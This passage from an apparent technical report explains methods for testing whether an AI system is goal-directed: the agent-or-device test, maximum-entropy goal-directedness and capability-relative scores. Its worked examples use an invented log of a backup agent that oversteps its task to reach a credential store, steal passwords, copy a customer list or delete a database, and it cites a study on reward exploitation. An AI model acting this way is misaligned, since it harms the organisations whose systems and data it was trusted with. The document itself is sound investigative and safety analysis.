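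The table shows the results for six paths. The scores are negative natural logarithms of the likelihood, so a lower score means a better fit, and a difference of 1 means the likelihoods differ by a factor of about 2.7.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Almost 0 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 99.9% |
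| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Over 99.9% |
| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Almost 0 |
| Towards magenta, then to green | 64.49 | 30.30 | Over 99.9% |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 8% |

The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. The test still favours a goal because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to get there.

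For the triangle that turns at walls, Orseau and colleagues prefer the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right", which needs no goal. One might also say that the triangle wants to avoid walls, but none of their four goals involves walls, so the agent mixture could not describe this path well.

The test for the path that changes direction uses a model in which the agent may switch goals. At step *t* the agent keeps its goal with probability *t*/(*t* + 1), so switches become rarer as the path gets longer. Without this model, the agent score was 92.14 and the device mixture would have scored much better. If no switches occur, allowing for them worsens the agent score by at most the logarithm of *t* + 1, which is less than 4 points over 50 steps. This penalty is small enough to justify using the model when an agent under investigation may have dropped its task halfway through.

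Investigators should look at the scores as well as the probability. For the random path, the 92% probability of "device" comes from comparing two mixtures that both do worse than chance. A model that gave each move a probability of 1/4 would have scored 138.6, better than either mixture.

Orseau and colleagues chose all six paths themselves rather than taking them from a trained system, and they leave a comparison with human judgement to later work. The experiments show that the test sorts clear cases as its designers expected, but not how often it would be right about a real system.

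### Scoring the invented log

The backup agent took the best action for the credential store at six of eight steps, and each miss could have been any of three wrong actions. The likelihood of the log under that goal is

$$\frac{1}{3^2} \times \frac{1}{9} \times \frac{1}{28} = \frac{1}{2268}$$

The 9 is the number of steps plus one, and 28 is the number of ways to choose six steps out of eight. For the assigned backup, with three matches and five misses, it is

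$$\frac{1}{3^5} \times \frac{1}{9} \times \frac{1}{56} = \frac{1}{122472}$$

With equal weights for the two goals, the agent mixture is

$$M_g = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2268} + \tfrac{1}{122472}\right) \approx 0.000225$$

For the device mixture, the investigators must decide what counts as a context. Suppose the log records only the last response. There are then two contexts, OK and DENIED, and each occurs four times. The agent did N all four times after OK and K all four times after DENIED. Each context contributes

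$$\frac{3! \times 4!}{7!} = \frac{1}{35}$$

so the device mixture is 1/35², or 1/1225, which is about 0.000816. The probability that the system is an agent is

$$\frac{0.000225}{0.000225 + 0.000816} \approx 22\%$$

Considering the whole family of scripts removes most of the script's advantage. With the error rate averaged out, the retry script alone was 252 times as likely as the credential store to produce this log, but the family is less than twice as likely.

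Now suppose that the log also records the host name, the name of the machine the agent is on. The agent starts on one machine and moves on four times, and it never sees the same response twice on the same machine. All eight contexts are therefore new, and each action has probability 1/4. The device mixture falls to 1/4⁸, or 1/65536, which is about 0.0000153. The probability of "agent" becomes

$$\frac{0.000225}{0.000225 + 0.0000153} \approx 94\%$$

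The agent did the same things in both cases. The extra column hid the repetition that made a script plausible, because a rule for "DENIED on machine 3" doesn't apply to "DENIED on machine 4".

Too little context can also hide the repetition. The table adds a version with no context and one whose context includes the last action, as in the gridworld experiments.

| What counts as context | Number of contexts | Device mixture | Probability of "agent" |
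|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1/11550 | 72% |
| Last response | 2 | 1/1225 | 22% |
| Last response and last action | 3 | 1/2800 | 39% |
| Last response and host name | 8 | 1/65536 | 94% |

A longer log would widen the disagreement. If the same pattern continued for another eight steps on new machines, and the credential store again matched six of those steps, the probability of "agent" would fall to 0.5% with responses as the context and rise to 99.9% with host names included.

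Investigators need host names for many other purposes, so they should keep the detailed log, but they can include devices that ignore some of it. Averaging the four device mixtures in the table with equal weights gives a 41% probability of "agent" for the eight-step log and about 2% for the longer one. With enough data, the average depends mainly on whichever context reveals a pattern, so the uninformative host names do little harm.

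### The effect of the other choices

The list of goals matters as much as the contexts. If the investigators had considered ten goals, with the other nine fitting as badly as the backup, the 22% would fall to 6%, because each added goal takes weight from the one that fits. Investigators who list every conceivable goal would therefore find less evidence of an agent than those who started with a particular goal in mind.

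How the investigators model the goal matters even more. An intruder without the investigators' map could have acted exactly as the retry script did. Replacing the credential-store column with that intruder's actions raises the probability of "agent" from 22% to 99%. The test favours the intruder over the script only because it divides the weight for agents between two goals and the weight for devices among a large family of rules.

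The general framework can represent such an intruder, because Orseau and colleagues allow the modelled agent to be uncertain about its environment and to learn as it acts. In their experiments, though, they calculated the best moves from the full layout of the grid.

An analyst can make the same kind of choice about the device family. With two contexts and four actions, there are 16 scripts that assign one action to each context. The analyst could weight them equally and give them a single shared error rate, as the agents have. The probability of "agent" would then be 3% instead of 22%, with the same log, goals and contexts.

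McGregor, an author of the original test, proved with timorl and Virgo in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) that every deterministic behaviour is the only optimal one for some combination of goal and environment. Their proof uses an agent that believes it must act exactly as it does or lose all chance of success. One could describe the retry script as an agent that believes it will fail unless it does K after every DENIED.

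McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and a challenge for the 2018 test, because an agent mixture that includes such goals can fit any script. They doubt that explaining a real agent this way would often be useful, but their framework cannot rank one attribution of beliefs above another. An investigator using the test needs a rule that penalizes contrived goals.

### Charging for complexity

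One such rule, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, gives every possible program of ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ). A program 20 bits longer than another therefore starts out about a million times less probable. If any program predicts the system's behaviour correctly, the weighted mixture of all the programs soon predicts it almost as well, so the initial weights matter less as evidence accumulates.

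If every program counts as a device, so does a program that takes a description of a goal and works out the best actions. Orseau and colleagues call such a program an interpreter for agents. Given the goal "reach the credential store", it becomes a device that behaves exactly like an agent with that goal. The device explanation is longer than the agent explanation only by the length of the planner, and that difference stays the same however long the log becomes. If the planner takes 10 bits in the chosen programming language, the odds in favour of "agent" can never exceed about 1,000 to 1. A language with planning built in would lower that ceiling, so the distinction depends partly on the choice of language.

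To restore the distinction, Orseau and colleagues suggest the speed prior, which also penalises programs for their running time. Planning is slow, so this prior heavily penalises a device with a planner inside it. But the agent mixture isn't penalised for planning, so if one can also describe any device as an agent, everything may look like an agent. They therefore suggest penalising goals more heavily too, for example by using the weight 2^(−2ℓ) for a goal of ℓ bits. They don't derive the factor of 2, and an investigator would have trouble defending it against another factor that changed the result. The gridworld experiments used neither prior, so they provide no evidence about how well these corrections work.

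### Trained networks and accidental successes

AlphaGo's move-proposing network is a device by construction, because it is a fixed mapping from board positions to moves, but the test classifies it as an agent because it is easier to describe by its goal. The same difficulty arises with the language model inside an AI agent. Its weights usually stay fixed after training, and they map text to probabilities for the next piece of text, yet the model can still pursue a goal over many steps. A high probability of "agent" therefore doesn't rule out a fixed mapping, and means only that goals predicted the system's behavior better than the devices the analyst included.

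*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents differently, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. By that definition, a policy trained by trial and error is generally not an agent once training has stopped, because it would behave as before even if its actions had new effects. The training process and the policy together are an agent. The two definitions can give opposite answers for the same network, so an investigator who writes "the system was an agent" should say which definition applies.

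Kenton and colleagues also object to the 2018 test on the grounds that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, every description is already short, so a goal can't shorten it much. Short logs lead to a related problem. Suppose the log contains only the deletion of a database, and the investigators consider a single goal, for which deletion was the best of four actions. The agent mixture is 1/2 and the device mixture is 1/4, so the probability of "agent" is 67%, based on one action that the investigators chose the goal to explain.

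Their other objection is that a test based only on what a system did may classify it as an agent when it succeeded by accident. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, for example, is optimal for stopping the water. A retry script could be misclassified in the same way if the credential store happened to be the last machine on its route. Kenton and colleagues would widen the pipe and see that the rock does not adapt, but that requires an experiment, and an investigator may have only the log.

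### Later versions of the test

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that the original test had been tried only in small gridworlds, and propose a ratio that is easier to calculate. Its numerator is the probability of getting a given policy by choosing a goal at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it. Its denominator is the probability of getting that policy by choosing one at random, which they describe as a rough approximation of the device mixture. They train a classifier to estimate the ratio instead of adding up all the possibilities.

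In randomly generated worlds with ten states and four actions, the classifier's most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies that scored as goal-directed stayed put less often and could reach more states. But the calculation requires the action the policy would take in every state, and an incident log shows only the states the agent visited.

Xu and Rivera also experimented with Llama-2-7B, a small language model. They trained a classifier to tell from the model's internal activations whether its fine-tuning had used feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word) or on only one random token per text. The classifier still worked on models fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems. Sparse feedback is only a loose analogy for distant goals, though, and recognising how a model was trained doesn't establish that it was pursuing a goal.

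Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, examine a system's internal states instead of comparing predictions. They ask whether those states can be interpreted as beliefs that change according to Bayes' rule, and whether the system's actions are optimal given those beliefs and some goal. This would allow for an agent that is wrong about its surroundings, such as one that mistakes a production database for a test copy. But the investigator would need a complete account of how the internal states change, and the method does not cover systems that follow Bayes' rule only approximately.

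### A verdict relative to the observer

Orseau and colleagues intended the result to reflect a particular observer's background knowledge and computing power, so they don't regard its dependence on the analyst's choices as a defect. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency depends on such choices. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that agency then couldn't be an objective feature of a system.

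Two competent investigation teams can disagree without either having made a mistake. A company that knows its agent's retry logic could report 22%, while a customer's experts working from host names could report 94%. A regulator or insurer who has to act on the finding couldn't resolve the disagreement by checking the teams' arithmetic or asking for a longer log.

The teams could still agree on the goals, contexts and weights before either opens the log, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. They could publish both likelihoods and the full range of results under the alternatives they considered. For the backup agent, that range would run from 3% to 99%, so they would have to report that the log doesn't establish whether the system was an agent or a device.

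## Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

The agent-or-device test gave results from 3% to 99% for the same log, partly because analysts can choose different families of devices. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) uses no devices. It compares each goal only with random choice, and it produces a score for the goal rather than a probability that the system is an agent.

### From a goal to a range of predictions

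The calculation starts from a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly influences. In MacDermott and colleagues' mouse example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Its position influences which way the mouse goes, and together they determine whether the mouse gets the cheese.

This diagram contains no goals. To test for one, the analyst marks the mouse's move as a decision and adds a utility that depends on the outcome, which makes the diagram a causal influence diagram. The utility is the analyst's hypothesis and need not correspond to anything in the mouse's head.

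A utility function alone doesn't predict what the mouse will do, because a mouse that wants cheese may be good or bad at finding it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility the mouse could attain, from −1 if it always misses the cheese to +1 if it always finds it. For each average utility, they take the policy that attains it and is otherwise as random as possible.

If the mouse averages 0.6, it finds the cheese 80% of the time. It could do this by always succeeding when the cheese is on the left and succeeding 60% of the time when it is on the right. But wanting cheese gives it no reason to do better on one side. The most random policy with the same average succeeds 80% of the time on both sides. Entropy, the average negative log probability of the action taken, measures this randomness. It is 0.50 for the even policy and 0.34 for the lopsided one.

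The formula with the rationality parameter β gives these most random policies. Each average utility between the two extremes corresponds to one value of β, and an average of 0.6 corresponds to β = 0.69. Negative values of β describe a mouse that tends to avoid the cheese.

### The score and its properties

The score of a policy π for a utility function *U* is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi_\beta(D \mid \text{situation}) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

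where the sum runs over the decisions *D*, and |*D*| is the number of actions available at each. For every decision, one takes the log probability that the goal-seeking policy π_β gives to what the system did, then subtracts the log probability under random choice. The score is the average of the total over the system's actual behaviour, using whichever β predicts that behaviour best. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

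For the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time, the best β gives an average log probability of −0.50, while random choice gives −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two directions, and a mouse that chooses at random scores 0.

The score measures how strongly the evidence favors the goal over random choice, expressed as the logarithm of a typical likelihood ratio. One run of the 80% mouse gives a ratio of about 1.2, which is weak evidence. Ten runs typically give a ratio of about 7.

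When the utility function is known, a policy's MEG score depends only on the average utility the policy attains. The lopsided mouse above therefore also scores 0.19, although its behaviour looks rather different. An investigator can infer from an agent's MEG score for reaching the credential store how well the agent did at reaching it, but not how it went about it.

The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so doubling the utilities should not change the score. An earlier method by Brian Ziebart, which infers a utility function from behaviour, depends on the scale. Analysts who plug a known utility function into that method get an average log probability of −0.13 for a mouse that always finds the cheese, and −0.018 if they double the utilities. MEG avoids this because the analyst refits β. Doubling the utilities halves the best β, so the policy and the score stay the same.

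Multiplying the utilities by a negative number doesn't change the score either, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a performance is to be an accident, and that consistently missing the cheese is no more accidental than consistently finding it. But if an investigator measures goal-directedness towards deleting a database, an agent that carefully protected the database could score as high as one that took every chance to delete it. The investigator should at least report whether the best β was positive.

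MacDermott and colleagues mention the simple correction of making the score negative whenever the system does worse than random choice, but they left it out for simplicity. The later score in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) does go negative in such cases.

MEG ranges from zero to the sum of ln |*D*| over all the decisions. A policy reaches the upper limit if it is the only best policy for the goal, or the only worst one. If several actions serve the goal equally well, a policy cannot reach this limit. For example, if three of an agent's four possible actions would destroy a file, an agent that always destroys it scores ln(4/3), or 0.29 nats per decision, instead of ln 4, or 1.39. The low score seems right, since an agent choosing at random would destroy the file three times out of four.

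The score is zero for any outcome that the system cannot affect. Every policy then attains the same average utility, and the most random policy is to choose uniformly at random, so assuming the goal predicts the system's behavior no better than chance.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that this result confuses having a goal with being able to reach it. They imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that has none. Every mouse in that grid scores zero, whatever it does. One can reply that zero means only a lack of evidence, but the same problem could arise in an incident investigation. An agent might search a network methodically for a credential store that administrators had already removed. Its MEG score for reaching the store would be zero, because nothing it did could have got it there.

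### Decisions that build on one another

An agent in a real incident makes many decisions, and the value of an early one depends on those that follow. The comparison policies have to take this into account, which MacDermott and colleagues do with a procedure called soft value iteration. It works backwards from the last decision. The value of an action *a* in situation *s* is

$$Q_t(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[U_t + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \sum_{a'} e^{\beta\, Q_{t+1}(a' \mid s')}\right]$$

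where *U*ₜ is the utility received at that step and *s*′ is the next situation. At the last decision there is only the utility. In ordinary planning, the second term would be the value of the best next action. Here it also takes in the worse actions, because the modelled agent may take one of them. The usual formula with β then turns these values into probabilities.

Suppose getting into the credential store is worth 1 to an agent, which gets in only if it picks the right one of four actions twice in a row, and suppose *e*^β is 9. At the second step, the right action has a weight of 9 and the other three have 1 each, so the modelled agent picks correctly 9 times out of 12, or 75% of the time. At the first step, the right action has a weight of 12, the total from the second step. Each wrong action has a weight of 4, because it leads to a dead end where all four actions have a weight of 1.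 The modelled agent therefore picks correctly 12 times out of 24, or 50% of the time, which makes it less reliable at the step further from its goal.

Finding the best β is fairly easy when the utility function is known. The algorithm starts with a guess for β, computes the corresponding policy, and compares that policy's average utility with the real system's. It raises β if the real system does better and lowers β if the real system does worse. The prediction score has a single peak as β varies, so these steps lead to the best β. For a system that never makes a mistake, β grows without limit, but the score approaches a finite limit.

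### When nobody knows the goal

An analyst may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing exactly what it is. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that seems to be influencing its users' preferences in an unknown direction. The analyst can define a family of utility functions and take the highest score across the family.

MEG also has a version for which the analyst names only the variables that the system might care about, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. This version covers every utility function over those variables. For the cheese, there are effectively only three, because the mouse can want it, want to avoid it or be indifferent.

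For larger problems, a second algorithm represents the utility function as a neural network and adjusts the network and β together. This search may not find the best utility function, so the result is only a lower bound on the true score.

The score depends heavily on which variables the analyst includes in the utility function. If they include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. They avoid the problem by leaving actions out, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative.

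Leaving out a variable can make the score misleadingly low. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to walk through small grids to a goal square. Some grids also contained a key that had no use. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. An analyst who considered only the goal square would have treated those moves as random errors.

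For these reasons, MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG measures the evidence a set of variables provides, and that a low score doesn't rule out a goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on how the possibility of human override affects an agent's incentives, points out that a high score on this kind of measure shows that some objective fits the behaviour, but not that a particular objective is the agent's own.

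One theorem helps when a log stops early. Suppose an agent wants passwords so that it can copy a customer list, and its actions affect the copying only through whether it gets the passwords. The theorem says that the agent must then score at least as high for the passwords as for the copying. More generally, if everything a system's decisions do to a later outcome *T* passes through earlier variables *S*, then

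$$\text{MEG}_T(D) \leq \text{MEG}_S(D)$$

The proof converts any utility function over the later outcome into one over the earlier variables, *S*, by assigning each value of *S* the average utility of the outcomes that follow from it. Every policy then has the same average utility under both functions, so any prediction based on the later goal can also be made using the earlier variables.

MacDermott and colleagues call the earlier variables "pseudo-terminal goals" because the system appears to want them for their own sake. An investigator can therefore find evidence in the log without seeing the copying. But the investigator can't tell from a high score for the passwords why the agent wanted them, and it might have needed them to finish the backup. The theorem also fails if the agent's actions affect the later outcome in some other way. For example, the agent's failed logins might raise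 an alarm that stops the copying even after the agent has the passwords.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried both algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of blowing the agent an extra square upward. The agent gets a reward of +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

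The first experiment varied how often the agent made a random move instead of the best one. The "known" column gives the score for the environment's actual reward. The "unknown" column gives the average score over several runs in which a neural network searched for the most predictive utility function.

| Rate of random moves | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
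| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the moves become random, as they should. The known-utility score is surprisingly low even when only one move in ten is random. In the second experiment, a policy with no random moves scored 37.8 for reaching a single goal square. The cliff probably explains much of the difference, because a random move beside it can greatly reduce utility, and the known-utility score depends only on average utility. An agent that competently pursues a goal but occasionally malfunctions at a dangerous moment could therefore score low for that goal.

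The second experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that the known-utility score fell as the task became easier, because more policies do well at an easy task, which makes success weaker evidence of a goal. The appendix figures mostly fit this pattern, though the score rises slightly between three squares and four.

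The unknown-utility score stayed high throughout. When the goal was large, the best policy still headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behavior better than the real reward did. Similarly, in an incident, an agent that has permission to delete old files from any of ten folders and always starts with the nearest could score higher for emptying that folder than for the task it was given.

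With one goal square, the neural network scored lower than the real reward. The network could presumably have represented something close to that reward, so the search seems to have missed a better answer. Investigators using the second algorithm can expect it to miss some goals, even in a grid of 40 squares.

### Scoring the invented log

We can score the backup agent's log by treating its eight steps as separate decisions. At each step, the best action for a suspected goal is worth 1 and the other three are worth 0. Treating the steps separately ignores how early decisions affect later ones, but it lets us do the calculation without a working copy of the network.

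For the credential store, which matched at six of eight steps, the best β is ln 9, or about 2.20. This gives a success rate of 75%, the same as in the inverse planning calculation. The likelihood ratio over random choice is therefore 81 again, and the score is ln 81, or 4.39 nats. The maximum score is 8 × ln 4, or 11.09 nats.

The assigned backup matched at only three steps, so its best β gives a success rate of 37.5%:

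$$3\ln\frac{0.375}{0.25} + 5\ln\frac{0.625/3}{0.25} \approx 0.30$$

With the success rate fixed at 75%, the backup did worse than random choice in inverse planning. MEG never penalises a goal this way, because the analyst can always lower β until the goal does at least as well as random choice.

A third utility function could reward the agent for doing N after OK and K after DENIED. This is the retry script rewritten as a goal, and it matches at every step.

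| What the utility rewards | Matches | Best β | Score | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching the credential store | 6 of 8 | 2.20 | 4.39 | 40% |
| Completing the assigned backup | 3 of 8 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 3% |
| N after OK, K after DENIED | 8 of 8 | Infinite | 11.09 | 100% |

The perfect score in the last row is the trivial result that MacDermott and colleagues warn about, since this utility function rewards the agent's own actions. The credential store row is harder to dismiss, because the investigators suspected that goal independently and the agent did much better at it than random choice would.

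But a retry script that produced this log would get the same scores. MEG compares the credential-store goal with random choice, and a script that follows a fixed rule is very unlike random choice. If we used the retry script as the baseline instead, the credential-store goal would score 4.39 − 11.09, or −6.70. An investigator therefore can't use MEG to tell whether the agent had a goal or was running a script.

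The scores also depend on how someone translated the raw events into actions. The table shows the credential-store score for the same eight steps with two, four or ten kinds of action. With two, the analyst records only whether a step was the best one for the goal. With ten, the log format also includes six commands that the agent never used.

| Kinds of action | Score | Maximum | Share of maximum |
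|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.05 | 5.55 | 19% |
| 4 | 4.39 | 11.09 | 40% |
| 10 | 9.53 | 18.42 | 52% |

Adding six unused commands more than doubles the score. This is consistent with the definition, since picking the right one of ten commands is less likely to be luck than picking the right one of four. But it means two teams can't compare scores unless they use the same list of actions. Dividing by the maximum reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

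### Why short logs score too high

MEG is defined for a policy, but an investigator has only a log. MacDermott and colleagues say that averaging over a set of complete logs gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's score. This is true if the analyst fixes the comparison policy in advance. But MEG uses the comparison policy that best fits the data, and in a short log that fit is partly due to chance.

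The problem is most extreme when we watch the mouse only once. An infinite β perfectly predicts a move towards the cheese, and a β of minus infinity perfectly predicts a move the other way, so the score is 0.69 in either case. A mouse that flips a coin therefore gets this maximum score, although its true score is zero.

For an agent that chooses at random among four actions for eight steps, the fitted score is zero only if exactly two of its actions match the suspected goal. This happens in 31% of logs, and the score is positive in the other 69%. The average across all logs is 0.57 nats.

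The backup's score of 0.30 is therefore no evidence that the agent was working on the backup. It is the smallest positive score possible with eight steps and four actions, so 69% of random logs score at least that high. An agent choosing at random would match the credential store's score of 4.39 or higher for a given goal in only about 0.4% of logs, though the chance rises if investigators try many goals and report the highest score.

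The size of the error follows from a known result about entropy. As *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) shows, an entropy calculated from observed frequencies is on average too low by about

$$\frac{K-1}{2N}$$

where *K* is the number of possible values and *N* the number of observations. In the eight-step log, each step either matches the goal or misses it, so *K* is 2. The entropy per step is too low by about 1/(2*N*), which makes the total score over *N* steps about half a nat too high. The exact calculation for eight steps gave 0.57.

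This error hardly grows as the log gets longer, while evidence accumulates at every step if the system serves the goal better than chance, so an error of half a nat would matter little over 800 steps. Several runs of the same agent would also help because MEG averages over runs. With ten runs, the error in the average falls to about 0.05 nats.

The error is larger when the analyst has more freedom to choose the utility function. If the utility function may assign any value to each action after OK and after DENIED, a random agent would score about 3 nats too high over a long log. If the values may also depend on the host name, each situation in the eight-step log occurs only once. Some utility function then rewards whatever the agent did each time, so every possible log scores the full 11.09 nats.

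An investigator can check for this error by simulating an agent that acts at random in the same situations, scoring it the same way, and reporting how often it scores as high as the real agent. If there are several logs, the investigator can also fit β on some and calculate the score on the rest. A single short log doesn't contain enough data to split this way.

### What an investigator would need besides the log

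MacDermott and colleagues state that "we cannot compute MEG purely from observational data". A log can show what the agent did, but the comparison policies describe what other agents would have done, and working out their utility requires an environment in which to run them.

For the invented log, the investigators used their map in place of the environment. The map gave the best action at each step, and the calculation treated all the wrong actions as equally bad. On a real network, trying the wrong key might waste a few seconds or lock the account for an hour. To learn which, the investigators would need a copy of the network as it was that night, including the machines the agent never reached. Researchers have rebuilt incidents offline, as with the Replit deletion, but a company network with many users would be much harder to copy.

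MEG may also be too slow to calculate. The CliffWorld experiment ran on a laptop, but CliffWorld has only 40 squares. An agent with a command line can type a practically unlimited number of commands, and its situation includes everything it has read so far. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG may be intractable in large problems and call their experiments preliminary.

Incidents with several agents are harder still to analyze. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice that smell the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, so the analyst has to model what each believes about the other, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An investigator could simplify the analysis by treating the other agents' logged actions as fixed. That would ignore how they would have responded if the first agent had acted differently, which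 may matter a great deal if the agents were cooperating.

Even a correct score applies only to the situations the agent was in. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first actions take them to different parts of the environment. For example, one agent might log in to an isolated test machine and run harmless commands there, while a nearly identical agent logs in to a live server and eventually reaches the passwords. Their scores for reaching the passwords would differ greatly because of that one login decision.

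A goal may also predict an agent's behaviour only because it happened to require the same actions as another goal in the logged situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions could distinguish the two goals, and they consider MEG's lack of interventions its main disadvantage compared with Kenton and colleagues' definition of agents.

### Work since 2024

MacDermott and colleagues presented MEG at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in December 2024. They planned to apply it to the internal states of neural networks, so that it would draw on more than behaviour. Later papers on goal-directedness often cite MEG, but nobody appears to have published a MEG score for a real incident.

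The closest practical work uses inverse reinforcement learning methods, which MEG adapts. These methods infer which objective a system is pursuing, whereas MEG measures how strongly the system's behaviour fits an objective. *IR$^3$* (2026) reconstructs the objective that a language model learned from human feedback and looks for signs that the model learned to exploit flaws in its training reward. It notes that such methods have rarely been used to audit models after training. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) also infers objectives from a model's outputs, and argues that auditors need to know how uncertain the inferred objective is. A single MEG score includes no estimate of uncertainty, so an investigator would have to add one, for example by simulating random agents.

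Arghal and colleagues discuss MEG but used simpler measures in their grid experiments. They counted how often the language model made an optimal move, and compared the frequencies of its moves with those of an optimal policy. They estimated the model's frequencies by running it ten times on each grid. They could not read the probabilities directly from the model, because once it had written out its reasoning, it gave its chosen move a probability close to 1. An investigator with one log would have the same problem, because the recorded probabilities would make the agent look far more certain of its actions than repeated runs would show.

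## Scores built for language model agents

A MEG score for a known goal depends only on how well the agent did. A skilled agent that made little effort can therefore get the same score as a weak agent that did its best. Researchers can try to separate effort from ability in language model agents, because they can run a model many times and test its skills one at a time.

### Effort relative to ability

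*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues, defines goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". The score compares the model's performance on a task with the performance that its abilities should allow:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

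Here *R*<sub>actual</sub> is the model's average result, *R*<sub>random</sub> is the average result of choosing actions at random, and *R*<sub>able</sub> is the average result the model would get if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the model fully used its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated the model's abilities.

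The tasks involve stacking three to five blocks in a text-based simulation. In one, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the readings have a random error of around 10%, so doing the task well requires measuring each block several times and averaging the readings.

Everitt and colleagues test how well a model can measure by asking it only to estimate the height of one block and recording its errors. A simulation then adds errors drawn from that record to the true heights of the blocks and stacks the two that seem tallest. *R*<sub>able</sub> is the average height of these towers over 10,000 repetitions.

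The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall. With five blocks, a tower made from a random pair averages 15 cm, and one made from the tallest pair averages 17.5 cm. Suppose a model's towers average 16 cm, but its measuring skill would allow 17 cm. Its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. A model whose measuring skill allows only 16 cm would score 1 for the same towers.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
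|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, making the lower one as tall as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same, then build the towers despite disruptions | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
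| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights in advance | All of these |

One disruption has a 20% chance of replacing the action the model chose with a random one, and the other has a 20% chance of inserting a Wikipedia passage into the response.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Even these two seemed to fall slightly short of full goal-directedness on the two tasks that involved measuring, though the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking any.

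No model performed perfectly on Plan and Execute, but the two leading models scored very high because they built about as well as they had when building was the whole task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost flawlessly when that was their only task but did no better than the other models once they also had to plan, which lowered their scores.

The length of the conversation doesn't fully explain the drop in performance. Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, and the models generally did better this way than on the whole task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

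The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a property of the model rather than the task. But all four tasks involve blocks, and the researchers would like to see results from hundreds of tasks in tens of domains. Without such results, an investigator has little reason to assume that a model that measured blocks carelessly would also handle a backup carelessly.

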